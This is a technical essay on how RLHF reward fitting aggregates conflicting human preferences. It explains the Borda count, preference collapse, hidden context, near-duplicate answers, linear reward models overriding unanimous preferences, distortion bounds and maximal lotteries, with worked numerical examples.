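|---|---|---|
| A over B | 52% | 44% |
| B over C | 57% | 49% |
| C over A | 65% | 57% |

Each prediction is about eight percentage points too low, which reverses two of the three majorities (B's over C and A's over B). The three errors are equal because each answer's predicted total has to match its actual total. If A's predicted share against B is too low, its predicted share against C must be too high by the same amount.

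C does well because few voters rank it last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over strongly supported ones. Critics usually object that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers. A bold answer gives 60% of people a utility of 10 and the rest 0, a safe answer gives 90% a utility of 3 and the rest 1, and a dull answer gives everyone 2. The bold answer has the highest average utility and beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. But the safe answer has a higher Borda score, 1.3 against 1.2, because 90% of people prefer it to the dull answer. Without the dull answer, the bold one would win.

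Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that an answer's Borda score is its average percentile across the population, where its percentile for each person is the share of alternatives it beats (counting ties as half). An answer at the bottom of someone's list therefore counts the same whether it would bore them or harm them, so choosing answers by Borda score can greatly reduce welfare.

### From a slight preference to a near-certain answer

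The next stage of training can turn small gaps in reward into large differences in behaviour, especially when the drift penalty β is small. C's reward is only 0.058 higher than B's, and most voters prefer B. If the starting model gives A, B and C equally often, the trained model gives C 37% of the time when β = 1, 62% when β = 0.1 and 99.7% when β = 0.01.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls it *preference collapse* when training virtually eliminates the answers that a minority prefers. If 51% of annotators prefer one of two answers and the reward model is accurate, a policy trained without a drift penalty gives that answer every time. With the penalty, even at β = 1, the policy reproduces the 51–49 split only if the starting model was equally likely to give either answer.

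To see how often starting models are this balanced, they generated two answers to each prompt with two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One answer was usually far more probable than the other under the starting model, whereas the reward model's preferences were much less lopsided. They suspect that length is part of the cause, because each additional word lowers the probability of the whole answer. The length effect probably exaggerates the problem, because a long answer can be worded in many ways, so its content may be common even if each exact wording is rare.

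Their remedy replaces the drift penalty with a bonus of −log π(y | x), which encourages varied answers. The best policy then gives each answer with a probability proportional to e^r, and for two answers this matches the annotators' split. Used alone, the bonus made OPT-1.3B write unnatural text, with a perplexity (a measure of how improbable text is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They therefore applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably probable under the starting model, and kept the drift penalty for the rest. The divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

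However, a policy that matches the reward model does not always reflect people's preferences. For the 23 voters, the matched policy would give C most often, 37% of the time, although only 26% of voters rank C first. A later paper, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), proposes dividing the population into groups without internal cycles and giving each group's preferred answers in proportion to its size. It suggests approximating this by giving each answer in proportion to the share of people who rank it first, which here would mean A 35% of the time, B 39% and C 26%. This is the same as drawing one ballot at random and choosing that voter's favourite. The paper proves that RLHF does not generally achieve its target.

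### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement between annotators as one case of *hidden context*, their term for anything that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are who the annotator is, which instructions they followed, or a passing mood. In their invented example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US federal aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students may miss information they need to afford college. The reward model cannot account for this because its data does not include users' incomes.

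Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one number. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer a to answer b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version learns probabilities for ten evenly spaced reward values. A wide range is meant to signal hidden context, and unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty it need not shrink as data accumulate. But the formula treats the two rewards as independent, although the same annotator judges both answers. If people differ greatly in how much they like two answers but all slightly prefer the first, the formula predicts a nearly even split when the vote would be unanimous.

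Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method by mixing two criteria. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators had compared some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The criterion was identifiable from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. They therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data using the opposite criterion, which made the hidden context partly artificial. The labels were also noisy, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the original annotators 63% of the time when it used the same criterion.

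They trained versions of Llama-2-7B as reward models and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with annotators about which answer was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
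|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, average reward | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, average reward | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution reduced the jailbreak rate only when each answer was judged by the 1st percentile of its range, where helpful but harmful answers scored badly. The method also detected the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. (The ten-value version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.) These are small models from 2023, and the test scored ready-made answers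 without training a chatbot, so we can infer little about current systems from the jailbreak rates.

Judging answers by the 1st percentile also changes the aggregation rule. An answer's score then depends on the harshest judgment of it, which is similar to maximising the lowest score that any group gives. This makes sense if the harshest judgment is about danger. If annotators merely have different tastes, it penalises every distinctive answer, and the chatbot may become even blander than under the Borda count.

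### Taking a majority vote first

Developers can change the voting rule without changing the formula they minimise. If several annotators judge each pair and developers keep only the majority's verdict, every share P(y ≻ z) becomes 0 or 1. With the penalty on large rewards, the proof still applies, but an answer's total is now the number of other answers it beats by majority. The *Copeland rule* ranks answers by this number.

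Xiao and colleagues prove this equivalence, and also that the resulting rule respects unanimity and puts first any answer that beats all the others by majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example where the Borda count and the Copeland rule differ. Two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins the Borda count with 7 points to 6 for blue and 2 for green, although blue is most people's favourite. Blue wins under the Copeland rule because it beats both of the other colours.

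According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers already take majority votes to remove noise, which makes a 51–49 split look the same as a unanimous choice. For two answers, ordinary fitting turns a 51% majority into a reward gap of 0.04. With majority labels, only the penalty on large rewards limits the gap, so the minority's preferred answer can disappear much sooner. For the 23 voters, however, each of the three answers wins one contest, so all three get the same reward and the trained model gives them as often as the starting model did.

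Some voting rules need more information than pairwise shares contain. Two people with the rankings A > B > C and C > B > A split evenly on every pair, and so do two people with the rankings B > A > C and C > A > B. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first case and one person's favourite in the second. Instant runoff counts first places, so it needs fuller rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that among rules that award points by position, only the Borda count and its equivalents can be computed from pairwise shares alone.

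Usually only one person judges each comparison, because a second judgment would double the cost. A single vote is always a majority, so ordinary fitting then coincides with the Copeland rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that when each pair has exactly one label, an answer that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward, and if one ranking agrees with every label, the rewards reproduce it. They suggest this helps explain why RLHF works well, but call the agreement "largely incidental" because it results from saving money.

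This explanation is weak because the theorem applies to the collected labels, not to the wider population. Suppose a different voter, chosen at random from the 23, judges each pair. C wins both its comparisons about 28% of the time, B 27% and A 18%. In the remaining 26% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three answers get the same reward. If one annotator ranks all the answers to a prompt, as OpenAI's contractors did, no cycle can occur, but the "majority" is then one person.

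A real reward model also pools information across answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* emphasises that the features a reward model computes determine which answers it can score differently. If many similar answers, each judged by a different person, have nearly the same features, their labels count much like repeated votes on one answer. The fitted ranking should then move back towards the population's Borda ranking.

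### Near-copies

The Borda count is sensitive to *clones*, which are nearly identical alternatives. If someone adds a copy of B to the 23-voter election and every voter ranks it directly below B, then B wins 11 comparisons against A, 13 against C and all 23 against its copy, for a total of 47 points. C wins 15 against A and 10 against each version of B, for a total of 35. B has overtaken C although no voter has changed their mind about A, B or C. Even if voters were split evenly between B and its copy, each version would have 35.5 points and still beat C.

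Majority labels do not solve the problem. Under the Copeland rule, A, B and C tie with one win each before the copy is added. Afterwards, A and B have two wins each and C and the copy have one each, so C drops out of the tie. Ranked pairs, however, elects B with or without the copy.

Halpern and colleagues note that language models tend to produce many versions of a few basic answers, with different wording, order or length. Near-copies are therefore common in AI training, and the number of versions in the data can affect the rewards.

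To avoid this, Procaccia and colleagues require that when an answer sufficiently close to an existing one is added, the two get nearly equal rewards and the other rewards barely change. They prove that standard fitting fails this condition and propose a weighted version that meets it.

Their method represents answers as points in a space. An answer's weight is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. In their example, the space is a square, and the answers at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a new answer close to the third one gives the new answer a weight of about 0.395 and reduces the third answer's weight to 0.025. The other two weights change only slightly, to about 0.34 and 0.24. With these weights, the fitted rewards rank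 answers by a weighted Borda score.

In the 23-voter election, if A and C have a weight of one third each, and B and its copy one sixth each, C is again ahead of B, by the equivalent of 25 points to 24. But this requires voters to be split evenly between B and its copy. If they all prefer B to the copy, B stays ahead even with the weights. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that each person assigns similar utilities to similar answers and chooses almost at random between answers whose utilities are close. Annotators who consistently prefer the shorter of two equivalent answers would not fit these assumptions.

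Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, descriptions focusing on romance got the highest average reward in the original data, but descriptions focusing on art got the highest after near-copies were added. With weighted fitting, the averages were about the same in both datasets. The test used only one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers say it does not show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

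The weights also depend on how developers measure similarity. The Paris experiment used an OpenAI model that turns text into a list of numbers, and treated the space of possible answers as a cube containing those lists. Other choices of space gave similar results there, but Halpern and colleagues point out that developers using the method must decide which answers count as close instead of finding duplicates. For someone who has lost a relative, a Christian reply and a Buddhist one might be entirely different answers. If the measure places them close together because both are gentle and religious, they will share roughly the weight of one answer, while an unusually worded secular reply may get a large weight.

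## When does a trained reward model overrule a preference that everyone shares?

A reward model often can't put answers in every order that a voting rule could, because it uses one set of parameters to score every answer to every prompt. Adjusting those parameters to raise one answer's score changes other scores too. Fitted rewards follow the Borda count, and therefore preserve unanimous preferences, only if developers can set each reward separately.

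A model with a single parameter shows the difference. Suppose it scores an answer by multiplying its length by a weight, and that in the 23-voter election A is one paragraph long, C two and B three. Unless the weight is zero, which produces a tie, the model must rank them either A, C, B or B, C, A, so C, the Borda winner, can never come first. Fitting produces a positive weight, so B wins.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge and colleagues call the general version of this problem *linear social choice*. As in Dai and Fleisig's voting model, each annotator ranks answers by a weighted sum of known features, using their own weights. The reward of an answer y with features φ₁(y) to φ_d(y) must be such a sum too:

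r(y) = θ₁φ₁(y) + … + θ_dφ_d(y)

The features stay fixed, and fitting changes only the weights θ. Halpern and colleagues note that some real reward models work this way. Developers remove the final layer of a pretrained language model, use that layer's inputs as features, and train a new final layer on people's comparisons.

### A unanimous preference reversed

Ge and colleagues prove that a linear model can reverse a unanimous preference even when developers have everyone's complete ranking. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry model and every other standard method that minimises a convex loss, a penalty that never rises less steeply as a prediction gets worse. For each such loss, there are features and annotators for which the fitted model ranks one answer above another that every annotator prefers. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*,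 point out an incorrect parameter value in the proof, but correcting it leaves the theorem intact.)

The proof uses six answers, but four are enough. Suppose the two features are warmth and detail. Two thirds of annotators give warmth a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 5. The other third give warmth a weight of −1 and detail a weight of 0.

| Answer | Warmth | Detail | Score for two thirds | Score for one third | Fitted reward |
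|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 2 | 1 | 7 | −2 | 0.84 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 6 | −1 | 0.57 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.007 |

Everyone prefers T to S, but the fitted model ranks S above T. The Borda count would rank them correctly. With three annotators, two of them from the larger group, T gets 5 points and S gets 2.

The annotators split two to one on every other pair, and these five pairs largely determine the weights. For a single pair, a reward gap of ln 2, about 0.69, fits a two-to-one split best. But the gap between Q and S must equal the gap between Q and R plus the gap between R and S, so all three cannot be 0.69. The best compromise is 0.84, 0.27 and 0.57, respectively. Q and R differ only by one unit of warmth, so the weight on warmth is 0.27. R and S differ by one unit of each feature, so the weight on detail is 0.57 − 0.27 = 0.30. T's reward is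 then −0.05 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.30, slightly below zero.

To put T above S, the model would have to weight detail more than 2.5 times as heavily as warmth. The best weights with that ratio increase the loss by only about 0.05%, but S and T have such similar features that changing the weights barely affects the predicted vote between them, so their comparison has little influence on the fit. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to spending a limited budget. Disagreement among annotators keeps the weights small, and the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences in features have the most influence on how the model divides weight among the features. An explicit cap on the size of the weights can have the same effect even with a single annotator, causing the model to reverse that annotator's own preference.

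The reversal hardly matters in this example, because S and T have the lowest rewards and the trained chatbot would seldom give either. But if all the annotators reversed their rankings, the fitted rewards would change sign and T would have the highest reward, although everyone would now prefer S to T. If the starting model gave the four answers equally often, the chatbot trained with β = 0.01 would give T 68% of the time and S 32%.

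### Rules that respect unanimity

Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting would repair the example. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting to majority labels finds a ranking that agrees with every majority whenever the linear model can produce one. Here that is the larger group's ranking, Q, R, T, S. When the model cannot produce such a ranking, it has to reverse at least one majority, and the labels do not show which majorities are unanimous. In the linear model, every rule that uses only the direction of each majority therefore violates unanimity in some cases.

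Their remedy is called *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. It works as follows:

1. Count how many other answers each answer beats by majority. This is its Copeland score.
2. List every pair on which all annotators agree.
3. Try the answers in order of Copeland score, starting with the highest. Give first place to the first one that some set of weights can rank top while respecting every unanimous preference.
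4. Keep that answer in first place, fill second place in the same way, and continue to the bottom.

Each trial is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, and the number of trials grows at most with the square of the number of answers. If all annotators prefer one answer to another, the rule ranks the preferred answer higher. The rule also selects the ranking that agrees with every majority, if the model can produce one. An answer that is the favourite of more than half of annotators comes first. Moving the winning answer up in an annotator's ranking never makes it lose.

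The rule works only if some set of weights fits every unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that each annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the features, so any annotator's own weights would fit them. Real people may not rank answers this way. If a model sees only length and everyone prefers a medium answer to both a short one and a long one, no weight fits both preferences and the rule returns nothing. Developers who collect only a few comparisons from each person would also have to estimate which preferences are unanimous. The rule also sets only the order of the rewards, but the gaps between them determine how often the trained model gives each answer.

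Other voting rules can lose their good properties when only some rankings are possible. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that disagrees with voters' pairwise preferences as rarely as possible, and in an ordinary election it respects unanimity. Ge and colleagues show that it can violate unanimity when it can choose only from rankings that a linear model can produce.

Nasipuri and colleagues avoid the assumption about annotators by letting the rewards deviate from a linear model. They add a separate correction to each answer's reward and use a linear program to find the smallest total correction that makes the rewards agree with every unanimous preference, with a set margin between the two answers. The rewards must also agree with majority preferences, except for some that the method drops to break cycles. The total correction measures how far people's preferences are from any that the linear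 model can express.

The corrections apply only to answers in the data, so a new answer's score comes from the weighted sum alone. Keeping the corrections small does not guarantee a good weighted sum. In one of the paper's examples, with a single annotator and four answers, the weight with the smallest correction reverses four of the six preferences, while another weight reverses only two. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the weighted sum for its own mistakes.

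### Would a more flexible model help?

A linear model can produce any ranking if it has enough features. Nasipuri and colleagues note that it has enough when there is at most one more answer than there are features, unless the features happen to line up in some special way. With two features, a counterexample therefore needs at least four answers, the number used above. Modern language models supply hundreds or thousands of features, so the restriction may not matter for a handful of answers to one prompt. It can still matter because the same weights must also score the answers to every other prompt.

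Hollender and Kraiczy show that replacing the weighted sum with a more flexible function does not rule out the problem. For polynomials of any fixed degree k, they construct a set of k(k + 1) + 2 answers on which the fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference. The set has 4 answers for a linear model and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and parameters of limited size, and conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

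For any given set of answers with distinct features, a polynomial reward model of high enough degree can assign whatever rewards best fit the data, and it then respects any preference that everyone shares. But these theorems show that no fixed level of flexibility guarantees this for every possible dataset.

Better features can help too, because a model must give two answers with identical features the same reward, even when everyone prefers one of them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, by Dong and colleagues, divides a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from features that fail to distinguish answers, and the other from distinguishable answers whose majority preferences no single set of rewards can match, as in a majority cycle. The paper argues that adding features reduces the first part but can increase the second by exposing more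 cycles.

Suppose two thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the reward model's only feature has the same value for A and C, their wins and losses against B average out to an even split. This hides the cycle, and all the loss comes from the feature's failure to distinguish A from C. If a second feature separates the answers, all the loss comes from the cycle. The total loss is the same because the best rewards are equal for all three answers in both cases.

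An extra feature cannot make the best possible fit worse, because the model can give that feature zero weight. Yet Dong and colleagues often found that total loss was lowest at an intermediate number of features, both in synthetic data and in people's preferences about jokes and sushi. The rise in loss beyond that point must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting or the limit that their theory places on reward gaps. Their division of the loss still helps diagnose errors, since more features will not help a developer whose remaining errors come from cycles.

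### Would better-spread comparisons help?

In the linear model, only the proportions between the feature differences of two answers affect which one an annotator prefers. The overall size of those differences affects only how much the comparison influences the fit, which is why the comparison of S and T counted for so little.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a fitted reward model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, are all the same size, and come from at least two annotators with different preferences. The guarantee also covers answers that nobody has compared. With such data, if the total size of the model's weights stays the same, each annotator's loss depends only on the angle between the model's weights and their own. If the model reversed a unanimous preference, developers could turn its weights towards every annotator's at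 once. This would reduce everyone's loss, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

The conference abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* presented even coverage as enough to restore the guarantees. A later, more cautious revision includes a counterexample in which the directions are evenly spread but a unanimous preference still loses because the sizes vary. The researchers completed the proof of this counterexample with OpenAI's GPT-6. The revision also shows that fitting can contradict majorities even when the sizes are equal.

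In the four-answer example, scaling the six comparisons to the same size changes the weights to about −0.44 for warmth and 2.07 for detail. T now ranks above S, as everyone wants, but R ranks above Q, although two thirds of annotators prefer Q. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that a rule should always follow the majority here. With only two types of annotator, the model would have to adopt the weights of the more common type, and would switch completely when the other type's share passed 50%. Many developers would prefer a compromise.

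Developers can easily rescale comparisons, but covering hundreds of dimensions evenly is harder. They would have to give some comparisons more weight or collect new ones in neglected directions, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons this would take.

### How often does it happen?

Nasipuri and colleagues measured reversals in data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. For each question, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions and represented each of the 2,000 statements with 768 features from a small, ready-made text model. The table gives the share of preferences that each linear reward model reversed.

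| Preferences | Bradley-Terry fitting | Second version of the correction method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All of these | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The paper describes the overall improvement as a 16.12% reduction, but the reversal rate fell by 16.12 percentage points, or about 92%. The comparison favours the new method, which was designed to reduce reversals and was tested on the same preferences it had been fitted to. Because the model has 768 weights and was fitted to at most 3,000 pairs of statements, a good fit may be weak evidence of how well it would rank new statements.

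The figures also imply that about a quarter of the preferences were unanimous, compared with one in sixteen if all five people had chosen at random. Larger groups would be unanimous less often, and Halpern and colleagues consider full unanimity unlikely in practice. They study it because a model that violates it fails to reflect the strongest possible sign of consensus. A model can also overrule a nearly unanimous preference. In the four-answer example, if a few annotators came to prefer S to T and nothing else changed, the comparison would push the model even less towards putting T first.

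Halpern and colleagues also point out that developers often train the features along with the final layer, which makes the reward model much more flexible than a linear one. The 2.24% figure therefore applies to a simpler kind of model than many developers use. Dong and colleagues prove that repeated joint training need not find the best balance between their two kinds of loss, but they do not measure how often it reverses unanimous preferences.

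Complete agreement is more likely when the "voters" are a few principles, because with only two or three, many pairs of answers will include one that is better on every count. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, uses a written list of principles to guide the comparisons that train the model. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter, so reversing a unanimous preference could mean giving one answer a higher reward than another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

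## How much is lost when people only say which of two answers they prefer?

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers, but not how much they care. Suppose three people compare two replies to a mourner, and their utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 are as follows:

| | Secular reply | Religious reply |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Person 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.2 | 2.0 |

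The secular reply wins by two votes to one, although the religious reply gives higher welfare (assuming that utilities are comparable between people). If person 3's utilities were 0.4 and 0.5, the votes would be the same, but the secular reply would give higher welfare, by 1.6 to 1.5. No rule that uses only the votes can get both cases right.

People's inconsistency helps a little, because they choose less consistently when two answers are closer in value to them. Suppose each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(η · (u(y₁) − u(y₂))), where u is that person's utility. The precision parameter η measures how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. If η is 4.6, someone picks an answer worth 0 to them over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. Persons 1 and 2 then choose the secular reply 61% of the time, and person 3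 chooses it 1% of the time. Over many comparisons, the secular reply wins only 41% of the time, so the religious reply comes out ahead, as it should.

This doesn't always work, because the logistic curve flattens out. Person 3's preference is ten times as strong as person 1's, but it moves their choices only about four times as far from an even split. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of users prefer a new answer to a default by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer the default by M units. With η = 1, the new answer wins more than 51% of comparisons however large M is. If M is 10, RLHF still gives the new answer a higher reward, even though it lowers average utility by 2.3 units.

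Aouad and colleagues also work out whose preferences RLHF discounts. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of features and that the feature differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of everyone's weights, with each person counted according to the variance of their choices. This gives a lot of influence to people who hesitate between answers and almost none to people who are nearly always certain.

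### Populations that look the same

Two populations can produce identical win rates and still differ in welfare. With η still at 4.6, suppose everyone in one population values answers X and Y equally, so each wins half the comparisons. In another population, 18.7% of people value X at 1 and Y at 0, while the rest value X at 0 and Y at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses X and the majority chooses Y 61% of the time, so each answer again wins half. But the average utility is 0.187 for X and 0.081 for Y. Swapping X and Y gives a third population with the same win rates, in which Y is better. We could not distinguish the three populations by collecting more comparisons of this kind. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem disappears only if the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with the difference in utility.

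Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment* by adapting a concept from voting theory. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility.

They prove a lower limit on distortion by extending the example to many answers. A small minority loves one special answer and cares about nothing else, while everyone else slightly prefers all the other answers to it. The group sizes make every win rate exactly 50%. A rule can then only guess which answer is special, and with enough answers it nearly always guesses wrong. If each person supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

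(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

even with comparisons from infinitely many people. (Gölz and colleagues write β for η, but β already stands for the weight of the drift penalty here.)

The table shows this at three levels of precision. The last column gives the proven upper limit for RLHF without a drift penalty, which always selects the Borda winner. This limit is the square of the best possible guarantee.

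| Chance of picking an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | η | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

RLHF's true worst case may be better than the figures in the last column. Gölz and colleagues prove only that, for large η, it is at least about η, which is twice the best possible guarantee. They call 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case, though it could still leave people with as little as 43% of the best average utility.

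The guarantee gets worse as annotators become more reliable, because their mistakes are the only sign of how strongly they feel. If people never made mistakes, the Borda count would have infinite distortion, and even the best randomised rule would do worse as the number of answers grew. The results therefore depend heavily on the assumption that inconsistency reflects weak preferences, with the same η for everyone. Otherwise, differences in how careful or decisive annotators are would look like differences in how strongly they feel, so that a careless annotator with strong views would seem indifferent.

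### Comparing answers the model rarely gives

The drift penalty can make RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with η. Their construction needs three answers, which could be a thorough one, a brief one and a joke:

| | Thorough | Brief | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of users | 1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 4% of users | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons include the thorough answer, but the starting model almost never writes it. With η = 4.6, the joke beats the thorough answer 4.9% of the time and the brief answer does so 4.6% of the time, so the joke gets a slightly higher reward than the brief answer. The drift limit prevents the model from switching to the thorough answer but lets it move freely between the other two, so it tells the joke. Average utility is 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the brief answer. Hardly anyone was asked to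 compare the brief answer with the joke, though people would choose the brief answer 70% of the time.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, gives a more favourable picture. It attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and those the starting model gives. The paper studies a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. In a representative case, its distortion grows in proportion to η times B (ignoring logarithmic factors), where B limits how far the logarithm of an answer's frequency among the compared answers can differ from the logarithm of its frequency in the starting model. Without any mismatch, RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. The paper's plain-language summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers can therefore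 reduce the danger by asking people to compare answers from the model they are about to train, rather than reusing comparisons of another model's answers.

Distortion also depends on how developers pair the answers. Gölz and colleagues prove that if the choice of one answer in a pair depends on the other, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any fixed η. They apply this to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' comparisons. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so in the worst case its top model could be far less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. They do not show that this has happened.

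### Fitting only the direction of each preference

Aouad and colleagues propose fitting rewards with what they call the sign estimator. It finds the rewards that put the preferred answer first in as many comparisons as possible, whereas ordinary fitting matches the size of each majority as closely as possible. If every answer can have its own reward, the sign estimator amounts to the Kemeny rule, and for the 23 voters it ranks B first, then C, then A.

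Aouad and colleagues prove that the sign estimator, which ignores the size of majorities, ranks answers by average utility if people's utilities are symmetric around the average. Symmetry means that for every group whose tastes differ from the average in some way, an equally large group differs in exactly the opposite way. The strong feelings on either side cancel out, so the answer with the higher average utility wins most comparisons. Ordinary fitting can still get the order wrong under this assumption, which is common in economic models of choice.

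Without symmetry, the sign estimator can fail completely. In the paper's example with the 70% and the 30%, the new answer wins 51% of comparisons, so the estimator ranks it higher, however much the minority dislikes it. Moral and religious questions may often be like this, with a few people caring deeply and everyone else hardly at all.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated personas based on real users, without assuming symmetry. Ordinary fitting disagreed with the population's average preferences on 12% of comparisons, and the sign estimator disagreed on 8%. The sign estimator also reduced the angle between the estimated and true feature weights from 63° to 41°. It uses the same data as RLHF, but halving its guaranteed error bound takes eight times as many comparisons.

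### Asking for more than one comparison

Another option is to have each annotator judge the same pair more than once, far enough apart that they do not simply remember their earlier choices. In the populations where X and Y each win half the comparisons, two rounds would distinguish indifference from division. If everyone is indifferent, 50% of people would choose the same answer both times, compared with 61% if 18.7% love X and the rest slightly prefer Y. Two rounds would not show which side cares more, because in the divided population 31% would choose X twice and 31% would choose Y twice. A third round would show this, because 23% would choose X all three times and only 19% would choose Y all three times.

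Fewer questions are enough if utilities have a known structure. Halpern and colleagues describe results by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, and by Ge, Halpern, Kehne and Vorobeychik, which assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. With one comparison per person, developers cannot tell indifference from disagreement, but under mild conditions they can recover the full distribution of preference types in the population from two comparisons per person. They could then maximise average utility or choose an objective that gives more weight to people who fare badly.

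Cherapanamjeri and colleagues get similar results by asking people to pick the best of three answers. Echenique and colleagues use the time people take to choose, which can indicate how strongly they feel. A developer can record response times with no extra work, but would have to separate the effect of preference strength from the effects of answer length and reading speed.

Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower limit still applies with several comparisons per person if the voting rule gives no more than an equal share of the probability to any answer that loses to every other answer by majority. The Borda count and most other respected rules meet this condition. To do better in the worst case, a rule must sometimes favour an answer that a minority wants very strongly, even though it would lose every head-to-head majority vote. Many people would find such a rule hard to accept.

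### A lottery that no answer beats

Comparisons cause a different problem when majorities form a cycle, as they do for the 23 voters. Every answer then loses a majority vote to some other answer. A *maximal lottery* avoids this by choosing an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer or lottery beats it by majority on average.

For the 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of giving each answer. The lottery must at least break even against all three:

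- Against A, it gains 7 votes when it gives C and loses 1 when it gives B, so 7c ≥ b.
- Against B, it gains 1 vote when it gives A and loses 3 when it gives C, so a ≥ 3c.
- Against C, it gains 3 votes when it gives B and loses 7 when it gives A, so 3b ≥ 7a.

The last two conditions imply that b is at least 7c, and the first requires b to be at most 7c. So b = 7c and a = 3c, and the lottery gives A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11.

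C wins the Borda count but gets the smallest probability here. In a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, and C's is small because A only just beats B. As a result, gaining support can lower an answer's probability. If one of the four voters who rank the answers A, C, B moved C to the top, C's margin over A would rise from 7 to 9, but C's probability would fall from 1/11 to 1/13 and B's would rise.

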